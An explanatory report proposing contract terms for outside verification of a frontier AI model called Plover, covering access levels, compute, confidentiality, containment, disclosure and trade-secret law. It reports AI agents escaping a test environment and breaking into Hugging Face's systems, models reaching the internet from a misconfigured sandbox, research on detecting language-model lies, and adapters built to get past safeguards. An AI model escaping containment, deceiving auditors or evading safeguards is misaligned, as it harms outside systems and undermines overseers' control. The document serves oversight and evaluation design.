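The Department of War agreement's ban on enhancing or reverse engineering software would probably stop a verifier from investigating why Plover gave a wrong answer.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what evaluators can learn from different kinds of access with what they could leak. The table draws on that comparison, and its last column applies the defense ban. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it works on an input. Gradients measure how small changes to the weights or the input would affect the result.

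| Test | What it can reveal | What could leak | Under the defense ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, with safeguards on or off | Faults and dangerous abilities | Harmful answers | Allowed |
| Reading the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates of performance | The model's size and parts of its design | Doubtful |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that ordinary questions miss | Ways around the safeguards | Probably forbidden |
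| Reading activations and gradients | Internal causes of an answer | Design details and possibly some weights | Probably forbidden |

How much of this a verifier needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, how much of a model it could read and how many queries it could make.

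More queries and computing power helped more than inside access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Inside access was decisive in catching a developer that had substituted the answer to a different question. In detecting lies by language models, it was crucial that the auditor could read one hidden layer, but not that the auditor could read more.

The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, and the largest language model in the third had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. They do suggest that the verifier should start by counting the faults Plover misses, which mainly takes a large set of test reports. If the verifier finds a pattern it cannot explain, the agreement should let it move on to activations by giving written notice, without renegotiating.

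The agreement still has to stop the verifier from copying the product. It could allow the listed tests but forbid using them to recover the weights, reproduce the design or train a competing model. A ban on training any model with Plover's data would go too far, because verifiers often train a small program, called a probe, to look for patterns in activations. The probes that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies had at most 30,000 parameters, too few for a competing model.

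### Why one computer is not enough

If Plover has one trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, its weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. A processor with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a tenth of that:

2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4, so Plover needs at least 11 processors.

The model also needs memory for its calculations, so a real installation would use more. Even if a server containing several processors counts as one computer, as a lawyer might argue, Plover would need two servers, because AI servers commonly hold eight processors, which gives 1,536 gigabytes at this size.

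Engineers could compress each parameter to half a byte. The weights would then fill 500 gigabytes and fit on three processors in one server. But compression can change a model's answers, so the verifier might report faults that the version in use does not have.

Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For a model with one trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, which requires at least 84 processors to hold.

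The one-computer rule was a simple way to limit copies. An agreement for a model can do the same by naming the computing system on which the weights may run and forbidding copies anywhere else. It should also set how much processor time reviewers get, so that the developer cannot promise generous access and then supply too few machines.

### Files created during the review

The defense agreement covers material the recipient receives from the government. A model review also produces new files, some of which could be nearly as valuable as the weights.

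The agreement must cover Plover's answers, because a rival could train its own model to imitate Plover from a large enough collection of them. OpenAI addresses this risk by treating all outputs of an unreleased model as confidential information, along with any work the assessor created by using it, according to the contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The assessor needs written approval to publish. The duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which are protected for as long as they remain secret.

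Those terms protect harmless answers as strictly as revealing ones. If a company tested a model, found it dangerous and never released it, the assessor might have to stay silent about the most important result of its work. A narrower rule would let the assessor keep and quote the answers that support its findings, but forbid it to release them in bulk or use them to train a competing model.

Files of saved activations can become very large. If Plover has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every word or part of a word, the activations take up 3.2 megabytes for one word and 3.2 gigabytes for a 1,000-word report. Saving them all for 5,000 reports would take 16 terabytes, eight times the size of the weights. The verifier should analyze activations where the model runs and take away only its measurements.

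**Fine-tuned copies.** A copy with slightly altered weights is worth almost as much as the original, so the same restrictions should apply to it. Adapters need protection too. If the verifier trained one to get past Plover's safeguards, an attacker could learn from the file how to do the same.

### Secure rooms and contained models

The defense agreement requires security measures but sets no standard for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use monitored devices or work at the developer's site under controlled conditions. The most sensitive files could go only to a few team members, under a stricter nondisclosure agreement. The paper borrows part of this from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the knowledge could distort.

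Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a reviewer's job requires, and records of who opened each file. Those records would also make it easier to trace a leak, which is very difficult under the defense forms.

Brundage and colleagues also want the environment to prevent the developer from watching the tests, so that the developer cannot train its model to pass them. This is hard to do while keeping detailed logs on the developer's computers. The parties could encrypt the log and give the key to a neutral company, which would open the log only if someone suspected a leak.

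Special hardware may eventually let each side keep its secrets from the other. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected processors for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in production.

An AI model that can use other software could do damage outside the test environment, a risk that Sandpiper's navigation module does not pose. A promise not to disclose the weights would not cover this risk, because the damage could happen without anyone leaking them. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and that models had reached the public internet from it. The agreement should require whoever runs the environment to test its isolation before loading the model and to stop the review if the isolation fails.

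### Marking files that have no pages

The defense agreement's main restrictions depend on a legend. The developer could put one in the file that describes the model, but software that converts or splits the weights may drop the legend.

The agreement could include a list of every file with its license and hash, which would settle disputes about which version the verifier tested. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but fine-tuning does, so the verifier would have to add each new version to the list. The agreement's duties should apply to everything in the review environment, so that a file missing from the list stays confidential.

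### Competitors, investments and later jobs

The defense ban on ties to direct competitors would rarely exclude a specialist AI evaluator, but the same few organizations may examine several rivals' models. Charnock and colleagues point out that these evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. For example, an engineer who learns that Plover improved when its developer changed the order of the training data will still know this during the next review.

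Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under review and make everyone else disclose theirs. Because experts are scarce, they would allow a recent employee of the developer to do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

A long ban on later employment may be unenforceable. California, where many AI developers are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The verifier can more safely promise that, for six months, it will not assign anyone who has seen Plover's training methods to a rival's review. That person could still resign and join the rival, but would remain bound to keep Plover's secrets.

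A reviewer's other business with the developer can also compromise a review. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators opposed significant commercial ties with the labs they assess. Anthropic had chosen Accenture as an evaluator even though the two companies already ran a joint business group.

A verifier should also have to tell its client, before and during the review, about any takeover approach from the company it is reviewing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

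### Destruction with proof

The agreement's destruction clause should name activations, fine-tuned weights, saved versions, temporary files and backups. A verifier that promises only to destroy "these Data, and all copies" might reasonably think it may keep activations and fine-tuned weights, since neither is an exact copy.

The verifier can show that it deleted every file on the list, and the environment's records can show what left the building, but nobody can prove that no secret copy exists. If the operator encrypted the disks, the operator can also destroy the key, making any forgotten file on them unreadable. A representative of each side should witness the deletion and any key destruction and sign a statement.

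An escrow agent could hold the test questions, results and probes under seal for three years, so that someone can still check the verifier's work after an accident. The developer should keep the exact version of the weights for the same period, so that another firm can repeat the tests. The files should stay sealed unless a listed event occurs, such as an accident involving a fault that Plover had missed.

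### Training data

The developer can decide who sees its own weights, but its training data may include other people's property and private information. A separate schedule should therefore cover the data.

**Copyright.** If a publisher's license does not let the verifier copy its repair manuals, the verifier may be able to read extracts at the developer's site instead, but the developer should check that the license allows this.

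**Personal data.** Maintenance records may name the mechanics who signed them. The verifier does not need those names to count engine faults, so the developer can mask them. But if the verifier is testing whether Plover repeats private information, masking would defeat the test. The parties would then need legal advice on using a small, closely controlled sample of unmasked records.

**Unlawful material.** Data scraped from the internet may contain child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess. No contract can authorize a reviewer to copy it. The developer should scan the data for known illegal files before the review. If a reviewer still finds one, the agreement should require them to stop, make no copy and follow a reporting procedure that lawyers have approved in advance. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see some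 of the data.

Reviewers can answer many questions by searching the training data instead of receiving a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure for such data. The most open level includes controlled queries, while the least open covers little more than which topics and sources the developer included or left out.

Searches matter because random samples can miss rare faults. If Plover's training data contains 10 million maintenance records and 1,000 of them describe a cracked turbine blade, the rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 records would have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The verifier would need to read roughly 30,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, while a good search could find most of the cracked-blade records in minutes.

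The verifier should write its own search terms, since mechanics may describe the same crack in different ways, and read some of the results to check that they are relevant. It should also check for privacy settings that hide small counts. Suppressing counts below 10 helps protect people's identities, but it would also hide a fault that appears only six times. The parties can keep the limit for searches about people and remove it for searches about engines.

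### Warning others about a danger

The defense agreement has no exception for warnings. That seldom matters for Sandpiper, because the verifier reports to the program office, which can ground the aircraft. But a dangerous flaw in Plover could also affect airlines, and other developers' models might have the same flaw.

Existing legal exceptions are narrow. OpenAI's 2025 terms allow disclosures required by law or a court order, but few laws require an evaluator to report a dangerous model. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined critical incidents.

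Federal trade secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833) protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law, so the agreement needs its own exception for reporting such dangers.

#### Whom the verifier may tell

The verifier should be free to tell the program office everything at any time. It should also promptly tell the developer about any danger it finds, because the developer is usually the only party that can fix the model. If the danger is urgent and the developer does not act within 72 hours, the verifier should be able to alert a named government safety body and other customers, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The 72-hour limit is an inference, not a published standard.

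Warning other developers is harder. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that researchers often report a flaw to only one company even when it affects several. It proposed a standard report form and a central organization to pass on warnings. Until such an organization exists, the agreement could let the verifier describe the type of flaw to other developers without identifying Plover.

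#### What the developer may cut, and when

Developers have good reasons to see a report before publication, since the verifier may have made a mistake or included instructions for defeating a safeguard. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but its standard terms let it refuse approval altogether.

Anthropic accepted much less control over METR in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access still need approval to publish, but METR, which sees far more of the company's secrets, does not. Approval can therefore hardly be essential to protecting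 those secrets.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior, agreed on comparable terms with OpenAI in November. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

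These terms are much better than a general right of approval, but a developer could still remove the evidence and leave a conclusion that nobody can check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing an edited version. They also propose independent mediation for disputes over access, which could work for disputed cuts too.

For Plover, the developer could have ten business days to correct errors and request cuts, after which the verifier may publish. The developer could remove weights, design details, personal data and attack instructions, but not the finding, its seriousness or the limits on the verifier's access. If the developer needs time to fix a flaw, it could delay the technical details for up to 90 days, as software security researchers commonly allow. The program office would have the complete report from the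 start.

### Leaks that money cannot repair

A developer might object that no agreement can make it safe to hand over the weights. A court could order the verifier to pay for a leak but could not retrieve every copy. Even under an unlimited indemnity, few verifiers could repay the $200 million that Plover cost to develop.

This is a convincing reason to keep the weights at the developer's site, but not to refuse a review. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can use an interface to run some tools that read a model's internals, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

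The developer can also limit how much data leaves the environment each day. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, someone could copy Plover's 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 2,000 days, so a verifier working for 30 days could remove at most 1.5 percent of the weights.

Some risk would remain, because people can remember what they see, and ordinary queries can reveal information about a model or its training data. A developer that sells access to the public already accepts much of the risk from queries.

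### Control by the developer

On-site review has its own drawback, since a developer that controls the building can also control the investigation. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was an extreme case. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report.

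OpenAI's later program gives assessors more time but keeps many of the controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own safety tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves team members and chooses which staff they may speak to.

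Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one critic's complaint that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

The critics are right that these limits weaken the reviews. A developer can hide a problem without falsifying anything by steering assessors away from the employee who knows about it. Apollo's right to describe the limits publicly helps readers judge the result, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

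Better contract terms can reduce the developer's control. The program office, not the developer, should choose and pay the Plover verifier. The developer could reject a reviewer only for a documented conflict of interest. Reviewers could interview any employee who agreed to talk, without a manager present. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the verifier could treat the refusal as evidence against the developer, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

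Current practice suggests that developers will accept some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and required evaluators to be independent, with a rule that they should not own shares in the company. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture could obstruct a deeper review, because anyone who reads a model's activations can see how many layers it has.

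### Reviews without a purchase

The program office can insist on these terms because it is a customer. An outside verifier examining a model for the public has no contract to offer, so it needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires access. The developer can withdraw its consent, which gives the verifier a reason to avoid offending the developer.

A law would have to respect the developer's property rights. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on them, including health and safety studies. Congress later allowed the agency to use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and to publish some of the safety data. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its trade secrets without paying for them.

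The Supreme Court agreed that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 22, 1972,** the law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it.
- **From then until September 30, 1978,** the law guaranteed secrecy for data marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking that required compensation.
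- **After that date,** Monsanto knew how the agency could use and disclose the data and still chose to submit it in return for permission to sell. This was not a taking.

Congress could therefore give a new review law a firmer basis by announcing the conditions before developers submitted anything and making access a condition of releasing future models. Relaxing the secrecy of weights that a developer had already submitted under a promise of confidentiality would be riskier. The Court refused to let Monsanto block the disclosures because the company could seek compensation afterward, but compensation for a leading AI model could be very large.

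*Monsanto* may not support every such law. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit and distinguished it from permission to sell dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that releasing software is more like selling raisins than selling pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients in each brand of cigarettes public.

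A confidential review takes much less from the developer than the disclosures in those trade secret cases did, because rivals never receive the information. The nondisclosure agreement therefore matters even when a law compels access.

### A term sheet for reviewing Plover

The program office wants to know whether the fine-tuned version of Plover misses rare engine faults, and why. The verifier will work at the developer's site, and the program office will compare hashes to confirm that its copy is the version under review. The numbers are illustrations unless the last column gives a source.

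| Subject | Term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and payment | The developer, verifier and program office all sign; the program office chooses and pays the verifier | Inferred |
| Time | 30 business days | Inferred; Charnock and colleagues cite a European code that calls for at least 20 for most evaluations |
| Reviewers | Six named people; the developer may object within five days, only for a documented conflict | Inferred |
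| Tests | Questions, word probabilities, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Charnock and colleagues |
| Forbidden purposes | Recovering the weights, copying the design or training a competing model; small probes allowed | Inferred |
| Computing | 16 processors throughout, plus 96 for up to 40 hours of fine-tuning | Inferred from the memory calculation |
| Exports | One gigabyte a day; no weights, adapters or raw activations | Inferred |
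| Training data | Searches and up to 3,000 records read on site, with names masked; no copies | Queries from Charnock and colleagues; limits inferred |
| Security | Monitored devices, expiring accounts and a sealed log | Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues; sealing inferred |
| Containment | No internet connection; the developer tests the isolation first, and everyone stops work if it fails | Inferred from the incident that OpenAI disclosed |
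| Conflicts | No shares in the developer or a rival; six months before a reviewer works on a rival's model | Cooling-off from Brundage and colleagues; length and rival shares inferred |
| Warnings | Program office at any time; developer promptly; safety body and other customers after 72 hours if an urgent danger continues | Inferred |
| Report | Ten business days for corrections and listed cuts; the verifier may explain the effect of each cut | Explanation from Apollo's terms; period inferred |
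| Disputed cuts | An independent mediator decides within five business days | Mediation from Brundage and colleagues; its use for cuts and the deadline inferred |
| Evidence | An escrow agent keeps the sealed test files, and the developer keeps the exact weights, for three years | Inferred |
| Destruction | The verifier deletes everything else within 30 days, with a witnessed statement | 30 days from the defense agreement; proof inferred |
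| Breach | The developer may sue; the verifier's liability stops at $10 million of insurance unless it acted deliberately | Right to sue from the defense agreement; cap inferred |
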